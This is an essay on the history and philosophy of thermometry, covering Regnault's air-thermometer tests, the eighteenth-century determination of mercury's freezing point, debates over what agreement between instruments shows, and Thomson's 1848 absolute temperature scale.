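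In a mercury thermometer, a small difference in volume can produce a large error. The visible expansion of mercury in glass is about 0.000157 of its volume per degree, so the gap of 6.5 degrees at 350 corresponds to about one part in a thousand of the bulb's volume. The same discrepancy in an air thermometer's bulb at that temperature would shift the reading by about 0.6 of a degree, because heat has a much larger effect on air. Dixon used this to explain why variations in the glass seriously disturb mercury thermometers but hardly affect air thermometers.

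The table may also help to explain why Regnault's results differed from those of Dulong and Petit. They had found that an air thermometer reads 292 °C when a mercury thermometer reads 300, and the German physicist Gustav Magnus, working at the same time as Regnault, largely confirmed their result. With ordinary glass, Regnault found a gap of only about one degree there. He believed that Dulong and Petit had calculated the air temperature using Gay-Lussac's faulty coefficient, 0.00375 per degree. That mistake would lower a true reading of 299 to 292, as they reported, but it would also lower 100 to 97.7, and they had found no noticeable difference between air and mercury up to 100. Their glass could account for part of the gap, since the crystal thermometer in Regnault's table reads nearly 6 degrees above air at 300.

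### How the air thermometer worked

Regnault's air thermometer measured the pressure of air kept at constant volume. In the form that Dixon describes, a glass ball held 800 to 1,000 cubic centimetres of air. A fine tube led from the ball to the top of an upright glass tube containing mercury. A second upright tube, open to the atmosphere, stood beside the first. An iron socket connected the two at the bottom so that mercury could pass between them, and a tap in the socket let mercury out.

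Regnault first had to dry the ball, because water clinging to the glass turns to vapour when heated and adds to the pressure. Rudberg had found that undried air gave values of 0.384 and 0.390 for the coefficient, while dry air gave about 0.365. Regnault heated the ball to the temperature of boiling water and connected it to a small pump through tubes of pumice soaked in concentrated sulphuric acid. He pumped the air out and let it return slowly through the tubes. With a similar drying apparatus, he repeated this 25 or 30 times.

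He then filled the upright tubes with mercury and let some run out until the column nearer the ball stood at a mark on the glass. Dry air from the drying tubes filled the space above the mark. He used a blowpipe to seal the side tube through which the air had entered, and recorded the atmospheric pressure from a barometer.

To measure the pressure at 0 °C, Regnault packed the ball in melting ice. The air inside lost pressure and the mercury rose above the mark, so he let mercury out through the tap until the column returned to it. The column in the open tube now stood lower than the other, and he subtracted the difference in height from the barometer reading to get the pressure of the enclosed air. For a hot bath, he added mercury to the open tube until the other column was back at the mark, then added the difference in height to the barometer reading. He measured the heights with a cathetometer,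 a telescope that slides on a vertical scale, and could read them to a fiftieth of a millimetre.

He turned pressure into temperature by the same even division that mercury thermometers use, with pressure in place of volume. This would be exact if the ball kept its size and all the air were at the temperature of the bath. Neither is quite true. The glass swells, and the air in the connecting tube stays near the temperature of the room. Let P₀ be the pressure in ice, P the pressure in the bath, V the volume of the ball at 0 °C, v the volume of the connecting space, a the coefficient of air, g the coefficient of glass and t′ the temperature of the air in the connecting space. Because the mass of air does not change,

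P[V(1 + gt)/(1 + at) + v/(1 + at′)] = P₀[V + v/(1 + at′)]

if t′ is the same in both measurements. Each side gives the quantity of air as pressure multiplied by the volume the air would fill at 0 °C. Solving the equation for t gives the corrected temperature.

The corrections are substantial. In one experiment the pressure rose from 762.75 mm of mercury in ice to 1,696.86 mm in the hottest bath. Dividing the proportional rise by 0.003665 gives 334 degrees, but Regnault's corrected reading was 339.68. Most of the difference comes from the swelling of the glass.

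### A correction that relied on mercury

Regnault measured t′, the temperature of the air in the connecting tube, with a mercury thermometer. So after showing that mercury thermometers were not comparable, he still used one to correct the air thermometer he meant to replace them with.

NYU's notes give four reasons why this did no harm. The first is that the tube held very little air. Dixon says that in one form of the apparatus, the tubes outside the heated vessel had about a two-thousandth of the ball's volume. With that ratio, a one-degree error in t′ would change a reading near 340 °C by about 0.002 degrees. Even if the connecting space were fifty times larger, the change would be about a tenth of a degree.

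Mercury thermometers fail badly only at high temperatures, and the tube was close to room temperature. The two largest disagreements in Regnault's table are 4.64 degrees at 300 and 6.50 degrees at 350. Mercury and air agree closely between 0 and 100 and for some way beyond, so replacing the mercury thermometer with a second air thermometer would have made almost no difference to t′.

The remaining reason is that Regnault judged the air thermometer by whether its final readings agreed, and did not need to justify every step he took to obtain them. A bad correction might have been noticeable because it made the readings disagree, but not every bad correction would have done so.

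An error in t′ shifts two air thermometers of the same construction by the same amount, whatever the density of their air, so comparing them would not reveal it. The small volume of the tube is a better safeguard against this error.

### Air at different densities

Regnault tested air thermometers for comparability by varying how much air they contained. At 0 °C, the air in thermometer A had a pressure of 762.75 mm of mercury, about atmospheric pressure. The air in thermometer A′ had a pressure of 583.07 mm, so it was about 24 per cent less dense. He compared the two thermometers at six temperatures.

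| A | A′ | A − A′ |
|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | +0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | −0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | −0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | +0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | +0.29 |

(NYU's notes print the last two differences with a minus sign, which does not match the readings beside them.)

The air thermometers differed by at most 0.29 degrees, near 340 °C. At 350 °C, the mercury thermometers made of crystal and ordinary glass differed by more than twenty times as much. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer is "a perfectly comparable instrument" even when the density of the air varies.

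"Perfectly" is a little strong for a difference of 0.29 degrees, since Regnault put his experimental error at about 0.2. But a second series, reported in *High Temperatures*, suggests that the remaining differences were mostly experimental error. In that series the air in one thermometer was about twice as dense as in the other, with pressures of 1,486 and 751 mm at freezing. The denser air read 0.01 degrees higher near 156 °C, 0.09 lower near 259 and 0.13 lower near 324. In the first series the denser air had read higher at the top of the range. If density had a real effect of this size, doubling it should have enlarged the difference, not reversed it.

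### Sulphur dioxide and other gases

Regnault next compared air with other gases. He filled one thermometer with sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns to liquid at about −10 °C under atmospheric pressure. (Nineteenth-century texts call it sulphurous acid. NYU's notes label it sulfuric acid, which is a different substance and a liquid at room temperature.)

| Air | Sulphur dioxide | Difference |
|---|---|---|
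| 97.56 | 97.56 | 0.00 |
| 137.24 | 136.78 | 0.46 |
| 195.42 | 194.21 | 1.21 |
| 228.16 | 226.59 | 1.57 |
| 229.38 | 227.65 | 1.73 |
| 260.84 | 258.75 | 2.09 |
| 320.68 | 317.73 | 2.95 |

These differences grow steadily and always have the same sign, so experimental error cannot explain them. The pressure of sulphur dioxide rises less per degree on the air thermometer as the gas gets hotter. Its average coefficient fell from 0.0037999 between 0 and 185 °C to 0.0037923 between 0 and 257 °C.

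Hydrogen and carbon dioxide gave much better agreement. The figures come from *High Temperatures*.

| Gas | Air reading | Gas reading | Air − gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 141.75 | 141.91 | −0.16 |
| Hydrogen | 228.87 | 228.88 | −0.01 |
| Hydrogen | 325.40 | 325.21 | +0.19 |
| Carbon dioxide | 159.78 | 160.00 | −0.22 |
| Carbon dioxide | 267.35 | 267.45 | −0.10 |
| Carbon dioxide | 322.8 | 322.9 | −0.1 |

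Regnault regarded differences of this size as within his experimental error. He concluded that any of these gases would serve equally well and chose air as the standard.

The agreement is more surprising because the gases do not expand equally. At constant volume and ordinary pressure, Regnault's coefficient was 0.003665 for air, 0.003667 for hydrogen, 0.003688 for carbon dioxide and 0.003845 for sulphur dioxide. The coefficient for air rose to 0.003709 when its pressure at freezing was nearly five atmospheres. If he had graduated the carbon dioxide thermometer with the coefficient for air, it would have read about 2 degrees too high near 323 °C. Giving each thermometer its own fixed points removed almost all of this error, because the pressures of the gases rise by different amounts between freezing and boiling, but nearly in proportion to the rise for air.

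Regnault found that the law that all gases expand by the same fraction was only approximate, though he thought it would hold exactly for a gas of extremely low density. This removed one of the old arguments for air, but his measurements also provided a new one. Dixon concluded that air now belonged in the same class as every other thermometric substance. It deserved to be the standard because it was sensitive and consistent, but physicists could no longer claim that its expansion measured the quantity of heat.

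*High Temperatures* cautions that, since the coefficient of sulphur dioxide changes with temperature, the coefficients of the other gases probably change too, by amounts too small for Regnault's instruments to detect. A kind of thermometer can be comparable at a precision of 0.2 degrees but not at 0.01 degrees.

### What counts as one kind of thermometer

Mercury failed Regnault's test of comparability because he counted all mercury thermometers as one kind, whatever their glass. A defender of mercury could have divided them by type of glass. Thermometers of ordinary soda glass behaved fairly consistently, reading about 4 degrees above the air thermometer at 350 °C, and might well have passed if Regnault had treated them as a separate kind. The defender could also point out that Regnault had divided gas thermometers in the same way, by treating each gas separately. Air and sulphur dioxide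 thermometers differ by nearly 3 degrees at 320 °C, so gas thermometers would also have failed if he had counted them as one kind.

The comparability test is easier to pass when kinds of thermometer are defined more narrowly. If each instrument counts as its own kind, it passes automatically because there is nothing to compare it with. Passing is therefore informative only when a kind includes instruments that differ in ways that might have affected their readings. Air thermometers passed even when the density of their air differed by a factor of two, so users need not control the density closely, whereas users of mercury thermometers would have to control the glass.

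According to a circular from the US standards bureau now called NIST, the scale of a mercury thermometer depends on the composition and treatment of its glass, and even glass samples from the same pot differ. A single thermometer can also change. Dixon reports that strong heating altered one mercury column by the equivalent of 0.6 degrees between freezing and boiling. Makers in different countries could get nearly the same air by drying it, but they could not count on getting the same glass.

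Another reason to exclude sulphur dioxide does not depend on any temperature scale or comparison of thermometers. An experimenter can test whether a gas obeys Boyle's law by compressing it in a bath of melting ice, which requires only that the temperature stay constant. Sulphur dioxide departs from the law much more than air or hydrogen does, and it liquefies easily. No similar test favours ordinary glass over crystal. A maker could choose ordinary glass because mercury thermometers made of it agree more closely with air thermometers, but that would already treat air as the standard.

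Regnault varied the glass in his main test of mercury thermometers and the density of the air in his main test of air thermometers, so the two tests were not quite parallel. The calculation from the bulb's volume suggests that air would also have done much better than mercury if he had varied the glass, with an error of about 0.6 degrees against 6.5, even before any correction for the particular glass. But Granados Mateo points out that there are always more features to vary, and an experimenter has to judge when to stop. Regnault's judgement was reasonable for the features he tested and the temperatures he reached. His comparisons stopped at about 340 °C, and NYU's notes on the measurement of very high temperatures stress that he had not shown that air expands in proportion to temperature. Thomson admired the work but still regarded the air scale as arbitrary.

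Mercury thermometers remained in use because the air thermometer, a glass ball with two columns of mercury, was awkward to use in most experiments. But an experimenter who wanted accurate high temperatures now had to compare each mercury thermometer with an air thermometer first. Forty years later, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* (1887–88) still described the air thermometer, or a mercury thermometer checked against one, as the only instrument that could measure temperatures above 150 or 200 °C to within 3 or 4 degrees.

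## The freezing point of mercury and what agreement between instruments shows

Regnault made most of his comparisons above the boiling point of water. A century earlier, investigators had met a similar problem at low temperatures, where the mercury in a thermometer freezes and the readings no longer indicate temperature. They then had to find the freezing point of mercury, and by 1837 different kinds of thermometer agreed on it to within half a degree.

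### Frozen thermometers

In January 1735, at Yeniseisk in Siberia, the naturalist Johann Gmelin read −120 °F on a mercury thermometer. Birds were falling out of the air as if dead, and Gmelin thought that the thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be wrong about the cold. Blagden, in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), explained that the mercury had frozen and that the air was probably only a few degrees colder than −39 °F. Mercury shrinks as much when it solidifies as it would if cooled by some 500 Fahrenheit degrees, so the column drops a long way when even part of the bulb freezes.

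Some of Gmelin's readings moved in the wrong direction. At Kirenga in 1737 the thermometer stood at −46 °F for two days, fell to −108 °F and then climbed to −19 °F within half an hour. According to Blagden, the thread of mercury had frozen fast in the tube, and the column fell because milder weather melted the thread and let it sink into the space left in the bulb.

A colleague on the same expedition saw that the mercury in his barometer had frozen and sent Gmelin a note. Gmelin went to look and blamed the freezing on water left over from cleaning the mercury with vinegar and salt. He argued that the same mercury, once dried, had stayed liquid in much greater cold, but his only evidence of the greater cold was his thermometer.

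In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, put a thermometer in a mixture of nitric acid and snow and watched the mercury fall to −352 °F. He broke the bulb of another and found solid metal inside, which flattened under a pestle. This proved that mercury can freeze, but Braun mistook the low readings for real temperatures and placed the freezing point hundreds of degrees too low.

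### Cavendish's experiment

Cavendish, who had chaired the Royal Society's committee on thermometers, designed an apparatus to find mercury's true freezing point, and the chemist Joseph Black independently proposed nearly the same method. Cavendish's *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783) describes a small mercury thermometer with its bulb inside a glass cylinder of mercury, which the experimenter lowered into a freezing mixture. Cavendish knew that water, tin and lead each stay at one temperature from when they begin to solidify until they are completely solid. If mercury does the same, the thermometer should stop falling when the mercury around it starts to freeze. The mercury inside the thermometer should stay liquid, because its surroundings are no colder than the freezing point.

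Thomas Hutchins, governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, did the experiments in the winter of 1781–82. In the first, the inner thermometer stood at −40 °F for about half an hour. A second mercury thermometer, placed directly in the freezing mixture, sank for almost all that time as its own mercury froze, and reached −448 °F. In the next experiment the inner thermometer fell to −43 °F and then jumped back to −40 °F, which showed that mercury, like water, can cool a little below its freezing point before it solidifies. In several later trials the inner thermometer froze before the mercury around it. Hutchins also watched frozen mercury melt slowly around a bulb for more than an hour, and dipped thermometers into partly frozen mercury in an open pot. The thermometers again stood at about −40 °F.

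These results show that mercury freezes at a fixed temperature, which a thermoscope could also have shown. After correcting the thermometer's fixed points, Cavendish put the freezing point at −38⅔ °F, or −39 °F in round numbers. This means that mercury at its freezing point has shrunk below its volume in melting ice by about 71/180 of the amount it expands between ice and steam. To call this 71 degrees of cold, Cavendish also had to assume that mercury contracts as regularly below the freezing point of water as above it. He did not defend this assumption. Coxe stated it explicitly in *Travels in Russia*, writing that the mercury's sudden drop came from freezing and did not affect the regularity of its contraction while liquid. De Luc had argued in 1772 that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point and that alcohol does not, but his mixtures of hot and cold water could not go below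 0 °C.

Hutchins also had two alcohol thermometers, made under Blagden's supervision. Their makers marked the freezing point of water by experiment and 122 °F by comparison with a mercury thermometer, then continued the same divisions downwards. In freezing mercury they read about −29 and −30 °F, about ten degrees higher than the mercury thermometers. Blagden recommended converting alcohol readings to the mercury scale, because mercury was more familiar and seemed to correspond best with equal changes of heat. In 1795 *Observations on the best methods of producing artificial cold* described mercury's freezing point, −39 °F, as being as settled as that of water.

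### Pouillet's comparison of different kinds

In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with thermometers that contained no mercury. According to NYU's notes on the third chapter of Chang's book, he used a thermocouple, a circuit of two metals, here bismuth and copper, in which a current flows when one junction is hotter than the other. He checked it against an air thermometer in a paste of solid carbon dioxide, at nearly −80 °C, and the two agreed. (The notes say the carbon dioxide was mixed with sulphuric acid. The liquid was probably ether, then also called sulphuric ether, which Cailletet and Colardeau described in 1888 as the usual choice.) The thermocouple read −40.5 °C in freezing mercury, and six alcohol thermometers read within 0.5 °C of that.

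The table sets these results beside the earlier ones, in degrees centigrade. The current value is about −38.8 °C.

| Thermometer | Reading in freezing mercury |
|---|---|
| Mercury, Hudson's Bay, corrected by Cavendish | −39.3 |
| Alcohol, Hudson's Bay | about −34 |
| Thermocouple, Pouillet | −40.5 |
| Alcohol, Pouillet | −41.0 to −40.0 |

Chang describes Pouillet's result as a "consistent ring" of methods. The pressure or volume of air, the current in the thermocouple and the volume of alcohol all seemed to change in proportion to one another between the freezing point of water and the temperature of the paste. Regnault's main tests later compared thermometers of the same kind. Pouillet's instruments relied on quite different physical processes, so a peculiarity of alcohol, for example, should have made the alcohol thermometers disagree with the thermocouple.

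Pouillet's alcohol thermometers must have differed from Hutchins's, or they would have read about six degrees warmer. The simplest explanation is that Pouillet graduated them using 0 °C and the temperature of the paste as fixed points. In that case they agreed with the air thermometer at those two points by construction, and only their readings in between tested the agreement. An error in the temperature of the paste would then have affected all the alcohol thermometers.

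### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

A simple equation shows what each kind of comparison can detect. Let T be the temperature of a bath. Suppose that a thermometer's reading, r, contains an error c common to all the thermometers in the experiment, an error k common to thermometers of its kind, and an error e of its own:

r = T + c + k + e

When we subtract the readings of two thermometers of the same kind, the true temperature T, the error c common to all thermometers, and the error k common to that kind all cancel, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. When the thermometers are of different kinds, the difference between their values of k also remains, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement within one kind. But c cancels in every comparison, however many thermometers we use, and averaging the readings does not reduce it.

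The Hudson's Bay thermometers had this kind of error. Hutchins used two of Cavendish's small thermometers, F and G, which agreed on average to within a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit. F broke on the way home. When Cavendish checked G in London, it read 215.3 °F in boiling water instead of 212 °F, so its degrees were too small and its reading of −40 °F was 1⅓ degrees too low. The maker had set the upper mark without keeping the mercury in the tube as hot as the mercury in the bulb. Because F had agreed so closely with G, it presumably had nearly the same error.

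Cavendish discovered the fault because two larger thermometers, A and B, disagreed with the small ones. When F and G read −40 °F, one of the larger thermometers read about −44 or −45 °F and the other −42 or −43 °F. The larger thermometers' tubes held more than 900 degrees' worth of mercury, so the same mistake in marking the boiling point affected them more. If the Royal Society had sent only F and G, comparing them would have given no one a reason to check them.

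Pouillet's thermometers also agreed better with one another than with the current value. All seven readings lie between −41.0 and −40.0 °C, so each is at least 1.2 degrees too cold, more than twice the half-degree difference between the alcohol readings and the thermocouple. Cavendish, using mercury alone and an untested assumption about its contraction, came within half a degree of the current value. The spread of Pouillet's readings showed how consistent they were, but nobody in 1837 had an independent value with which to check their accuracy.

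Experimenters' expectations can also produce agreement. Braun reported that his thermometers of alcohol and of essential oils fell to at least 100 degrees below zero, which would have supported the extreme readings of his mercury thermometers. But the mixtures at Hudson's Bay never took an alcohol thermometer below about −36 °F. Blagden distrusted Braun's figures because Braun was convinced that mercury needed extreme cold to freeze and was visibly perplexed when alcohol fell less than mercury.

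### The principle of single value

Regnault's requirement assumes that a real physical property has at most one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. According to NYU's notes on the second chapter of Chang's book, he thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. If two thermometers read 200 and 201 degrees in the same oil bath, no further reading could prove that the oil does not have both temperatures. We conclude that something is wrong with a thermometer or the bath because we would not count a property with two values at once as real. Chang allows that such principles may be false and thinks we should try to improve them.

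The principle applies only when both instruments are in the same situation. The temperature of a badly stirred oil bath varies from place to place, so two thermometers in it can disagree without either being wrong. An experimenter can check for this by swapping the thermometers. If the higher reading moves with the instrument, the difference comes from the instruments. If it stays in the same part of the bath, the oil there is hotter.

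Comparing different kinds of thermometer requires also assuming that they all measure the same property. An operationalist, who denies this, could accept the principle of single value and still see no conflict between readings of −30 and −40 °F. This reply was harder to make against Regnault's comparison of mercury thermometers made from different glasses, since few people would have said that changing the glass changes the property a mercury thermometer measures.

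### How much theory a comparison needs

Chang classes Regnault's test as overdetermination, which means determining a quantity in more than one way on the basis of certain assumptions. Agreement between the results supports those assumptions. De Luc's mixing test also worked this way, but a mismatch in it could come from his assumptions about heat rather than from the thermometer. Regnault removed every assumption of this kind that he could, a strategy Chang calls minimalist overdetermination. On Chang's account, Regnault needed no significant hypotheses about heat or temperature beyond the one he was testing.

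The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments in physics never test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so if it fails, we can deduce only that at least one of these is false. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, add that this holds however many assumptions there are. Unless we already have reasons to trust some assumptions more than others, we cannot tell from a failed test how to distribute the blame.

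An experiment in St Petersburg in the winter of 1782–83 shows the problem in practice. The physician Matthew Guthrie stirred some mercury in a freezing mixture with a mercury thermometer, which sank to −305 °F while the mercury around it stayed liquid. Three claims could not all be true:

- Mercury freezes at about −39 °F.
- The thermometer showed the temperature of the mercury around it.
- Mercury solidifies as soon as it is cold enough.

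Guthrie rejected the first and suggested that other people had frozen impure mercury. Blagden rejected the second, because the mercury in the thermometer had frozen. He also suspected that the third was false, since mercury can stay liquid a few degrees below its freezing point. Guthrie's experiment could not show which of them was right. But alcohol does not freeze at these temperatures, and alcohol thermometers in Hutchins's mixtures, which used ingredients similar to Guthrie's, showed that the mixtures got no colder than −45 or −46 °F on the mercury scale. Blagden therefore had good reason to blame the thermometer.

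In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan defends this sort of judgement by quoting Duhem, who wrote that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments". A person can always save a favoured hypothesis without contradiction, but doing so may be unreasonable.

Regnault's test also relied on assumptions. It required a well-stirred bath, dry air, correct fixed points and an accurate correction for the swelling of the glass, and an error in that correction could have affected both air thermometers alike. Minimalism helps because an experimenter can check most of these conditions without a theory of heat, by stirring longer, drying the air again or returning the thermometer to melting ice. De Luc had no such way to check the specific heat of water. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem allowed that very simple rules suffice for comparing a theory with the facts in sciences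 where mathematical theory has not yet introduced its symbols. Regnault's comparison came closer to that condition than most experiments in physics, but did not fully meet it.

### When the test gives no verdict

Regnault was fortunate that his test favoured air so clearly. Chang points out that minimalism makes a verdict more trustworthy but cannot guarantee one. Several kinds of thermometer might each pass the test while disagreeing with one another, or none might pass.

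Something close to the first situation arose at Hudson's Bay. In freezing mercury, the two small mercury thermometers agreed to within about half a degree Fahrenheit, and the two alcohol thermometers to within about a degree and a half, but the two kinds differed by ten degrees. Comparability gave no strong reason to prefer either kind. Blagden preferred mercury because it was familiar and because of its supposed relation to heat, which Dalton and Haüy later disputed.

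Whether any kind of thermometer meets Regnault's criterion depends partly on how closely the readings have to agree. If every available kind fails at the required precision, the experimenter has to accept a looser standard, define the kinds more narrowly or build better instruments.

Investigators had no well-established thermometer for furnace temperatures. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank in the fire, but the pieces were difficult to reproduce. He connected his scale to Fahrenheit's using the expansion of a piece of silver, which overlapped with the mercury scale at one end and his own at the other, and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 °F. This put the melting point of gold at 5,237 °F, compared with the current value of about 1,948 °F.

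Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum, the pressure of air in a metal bulb, the amount of ice that a hot body melts, or the time a hot body takes to cool. Published figures for the melting point of gold from these rival methods ranged from 1,301 to 2,590 °F. Each method relied on its own untested assumption, such as that platinum expands evenly or that the specific heat of the hot body is constant. Chang argues that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

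The agreement was loose, since the highest figure was twice the lowest, but Wedgwood's figure was twice the highest of the others. If he had been right, several methods with different assumptions would all have had to be too low by thousands of degrees. This was a good reason to reject his scale, but it didn't help in choosing a figure between 1,301 and 2,590 °F.

### Common cause or convention

The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this kind of reasoning into a general account of robustness, in which a result is robust if several independent methods lead to it. Each method may be unreliable, but methods that work differently are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so when they agree, they are most likely all responding to the same thing. Suppose that, without a common cause, each kind of thermometer could put the freezing point of mercury anywhere in a range of 20 degrees. The chance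 that a second kind would fall within half a degree of the first is about 1 in 20, and the chance that a second and a third kind both would is about 1 in 400. Agreement among six alcohol thermometers isn't unlikely in this way, because they all depend on alcohol and could share the same error.

The calculation requires the methods to be independent, and Wimsatt warned that robustness is illusory when they are not. Pouillet had matched his thermocouple to an air thermometer, and may have used an air thermometer to graduate his alcohol thermometers too, so the agreement among his three kinds of thermometer is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. It still shows that the three properties these instruments rely on change nearly in proportion, which was not guaranteed.

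Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that agreement supports a modest form of realism. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained it from the electric charge on oil drops, in an experiment where that jiggling was only noise. Both methods assume that matter is made of particles, so their agreement does not test that. But neither assumes a value for the constant, and Isaac concludes that the shared value represents a real feature of the world. He argues likewise that stable points of temperature, such as the boiling point of water, will keep their positions relative to one another even if theories of heat change completely.

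Isaac's claim is convincing where it says that mercury freezes at a fixed temperature below that of melting ice. Hutchins's results support this whichever liquid we use. But the claim also covers the distances between fixed points, and these depend on the scale. Freezing mercury lies about 39 degrees below melting ice on Cavendish's mercury scale and about 34 on the alcohol scale of Hutchins's thermometers. Isaac can reply that measurement succeeds only when different methods converge, and that these two did not. The question is then whether convergence, once achieved, shows that the distances are right.

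Conventionalists such as Mach deny that it does. In 1898 the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued similarly that no way of measuring time is truer than another, and that the one we adopt is merely more convenient. On this view, Regnault showed that air makes a convenient standard because anyone can reproduce it, and agreement is only what makes a standard useful.

Comparability shows that a scale is reproducible and keeps bodies in a consistent order, but it cannot show that equal differences in number stand for equal differences in temperature. Suppose that two thermometers agree in every situation s, so that tₐ(s) = t_b(s). If both scales are relabelled with any increasing function f, stretching some parts and compressing others, the thermometers still agree, since f(tₐ(s)) = f(t_b(s)). Air thermometers marked with Dalton's logarithmic scale would therefore pass Regnault's test as well as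 evenly divided ones, apart from a change in the size of the discrepancies.

Agreement between different kinds of thermometer constrains the choice a little more. Suppose we mark air and alcohol thermometers at 0 and −80 °C and divide both evenly, and suppose they agree at −40. They no longer agree if we instead apply Dalton's logarithmic rule separately to the pressure of the air and the volume of the alcohol. For each degree of cooling, air loses about 0.37 per cent of the pressure it has at 0 °C, and alcohol loses about 0.11 per cent of its volume, by a figure that Cavendish used. The rule therefore changes the air reading to about −36.5 and the alcohol reading to about −39.1. Even division makes thermometers of different substances agree and the logarithmic rule does not, and this difference is a fact about the substances rather than a convention.

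A conventionalist can accept this and still use the logarithmic scale, by applying Dalton's rule to air and then marking the alcohol thermometer to match. This makes the rule for alcohol more complicated. Dividing the scale evenly is simpler, but simplicity is the kind of convenience Poincaré meant.

Isaac's opponents make a related point about modern timekeeping. International time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks that gives more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. As Isaac reports, the philosopher Eran Tal thinks the resulting stability is, in the first instance, a regularity in the behaviour of the instruments rather than in the world outside them. Isaac answers that no choice of weights would make the clocks match to many decimal places if they did not run steadily.

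Isaac is right that agreement between instruments depends on how the world is, and this counts against any conventionalist who thinks that one thermometer would do as well as another. But the agreement Regnault found was compatible with many ways of spacing the degrees. A realist who wanted to say that one spacing was correct needed a definition of equal temperature intervals that did not depend on air, mercury or any other substance.

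## Thomson's two definitions of absolute temperature

Regnault's comparisons gave physicists a reproducible scale but no reason to think that its degrees were equal. William Thomson found two definitions of equal degrees in the theory of heat engines. In that theory, the work that an ideal engine gets from heat does not depend on the substance inside it. On the scale he proposed in 1848, a unit of heat yields the same work in falling through any one degree. On the scale he adopted in 1854, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Neither scale depends on the properties of air, mercury or any other substance, but temperature intervals that are equal on one scale are unequal on the other.

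In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), Thomson accepted that Regnault had solved the practical problem. But making the air scale a rigorous standard required choosing one gas at one pressure, and no principle determined the choice. He therefore called the scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", close enough for practical use. He also rejected the idea behind De Luc's mixing test, that a perfect thermometer would rise equally for equal additions of heat. Experiments had shown that specific heats vary, so Thomson concluded that no such thermometer was possible.

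Thomson turned instead to a theory that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had published in 1824. He had not been able to find Carnot's book and knew the theory from an 1834 paper by Émile Clapeyron.

### The Carnot cycle

Carnot imagined a cylinder of air closed by a piston that moves without friction. He also imagined a hot body and a cold body, each so large that it stays at the same temperature however much heat it gains or loses. NYU's notes on the fourth chapter of Chang's book describe the four strokes of the cycle:

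1. The cylinder stands on the hot body. The air expands and does work by pushing the piston up. Expansion alone would cool the air, but heat flows in from the hot body and keeps its temperature constant.
2. The cylinder stands on an insulator. The air goes on expanding and doing work, but no heat flows in, so it cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder stands on the cold body, and an outside force pushes the piston down. Compression alone would warm the air, but heat flows out into the cold body and keeps its temperature constant.
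4. The cylinder stands on the insulator again. Further compression warms the air to the temperature of the hot body and brings it back to its original volume and pressure.

At any given volume, the air is hotter during expansion than during compression, so its pressure is higher. It therefore does more work in the first two strokes than the outside force does in the last two, and the difference is the engine's yield. Because the air ends in the state it started in, none of the yield comes from a lasting change in the air.

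In this cycle, heat never flows between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, so no fall in temperature is wasted. This also makes the cycle reversible. Driving the engine backwards with the amount of work it would have yielded returns the heat from the cold body to the hot one.

Carnot compared the heat in an engine to falling water that drives a mill. In his theory, the work comes from the heat's fall in temperature, and all the heat that leaves the hot body reaches the cold one. Suppose engine A gets 30 units of work from a certain quantity of heat, and a reversible engine B, working between the same two bodies, gets only 25 from the same quantity. Then A can drive B backwards. B uses 25 units of work to return the heat to the hot body, which leaves 5 units over. Since the heat is back where it started, the two engines could repeat this forever and produce work from nothing.

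Carnot considered perpetual motion impossible and concluded that no engine working between two given temperatures can yield more work from the same heat than a reversible one. Two reversible engines must therefore yield the same work, whether they contain air, steam or anything else. For a given quantity of heat, the yield can depend only on the two temperatures.

### The 1848 scale

According to Clapeyron's rough figures, a unit of heat yields less work in falling through one degree of the air thermometer at high temperatures than at low ones. Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat passing from one body to another that is one degree colder yields the same amount of work, whatever the temperature of the first body.

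This definition avoids the circularity problem only if an experimenter can measure work and heat without already having a temperature scale. The experimenter can measure work by the height to which it raises a weight. Heat can be measured by how much of a standard substance it raises from one fixed temperature to another, as Thomson later explained in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851). The experimenter can use a thermoscope to recognise the two temperatures and need not know how many degrees lie between them.

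Nobody could build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson calculated what one would yield. He used Carnot's ideal steam engine, in which the cylinder contains water and steam. Let k be the heat needed to produce a unit volume of steam. When H units of heat enter, a volume H/k of steam forms and a much smaller volume of water disappears. If σ is the density of steam divided by the density of water, the piston moves through a volume of (1 − σ)H/k. On the return stroke, the temperature is lower by a small amount dt and the steam pressure is lower by dp. The net work is the volume multiplied by the difference in pressure, so one unit of heat falling through one degree yields

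μ = [(1 − σ)/k] × dp/dt

Physicists call μ Carnot's function. Carnot's argument implies that it has the same value for every substance at a given temperature, although the values here come from measurements of steam.

Regnault's steam tables gave the heat needed to produce a given weight of steam. Thomson needed the heat for a given volume, which depends on the density of steam. Regnault had not yet measured the density, so Thomson calculated it from the gas laws and warned that the result might be badly wrong near 230 °C. William Steele, of Cambridge, worked out the yield of each air degree, added the yields together and set the new scale to match the old one at 0 and 100. The table gives some of the results from NYU's notes.

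| Air thermometer | 1848 scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 77.4 |
| 100 | 100 |
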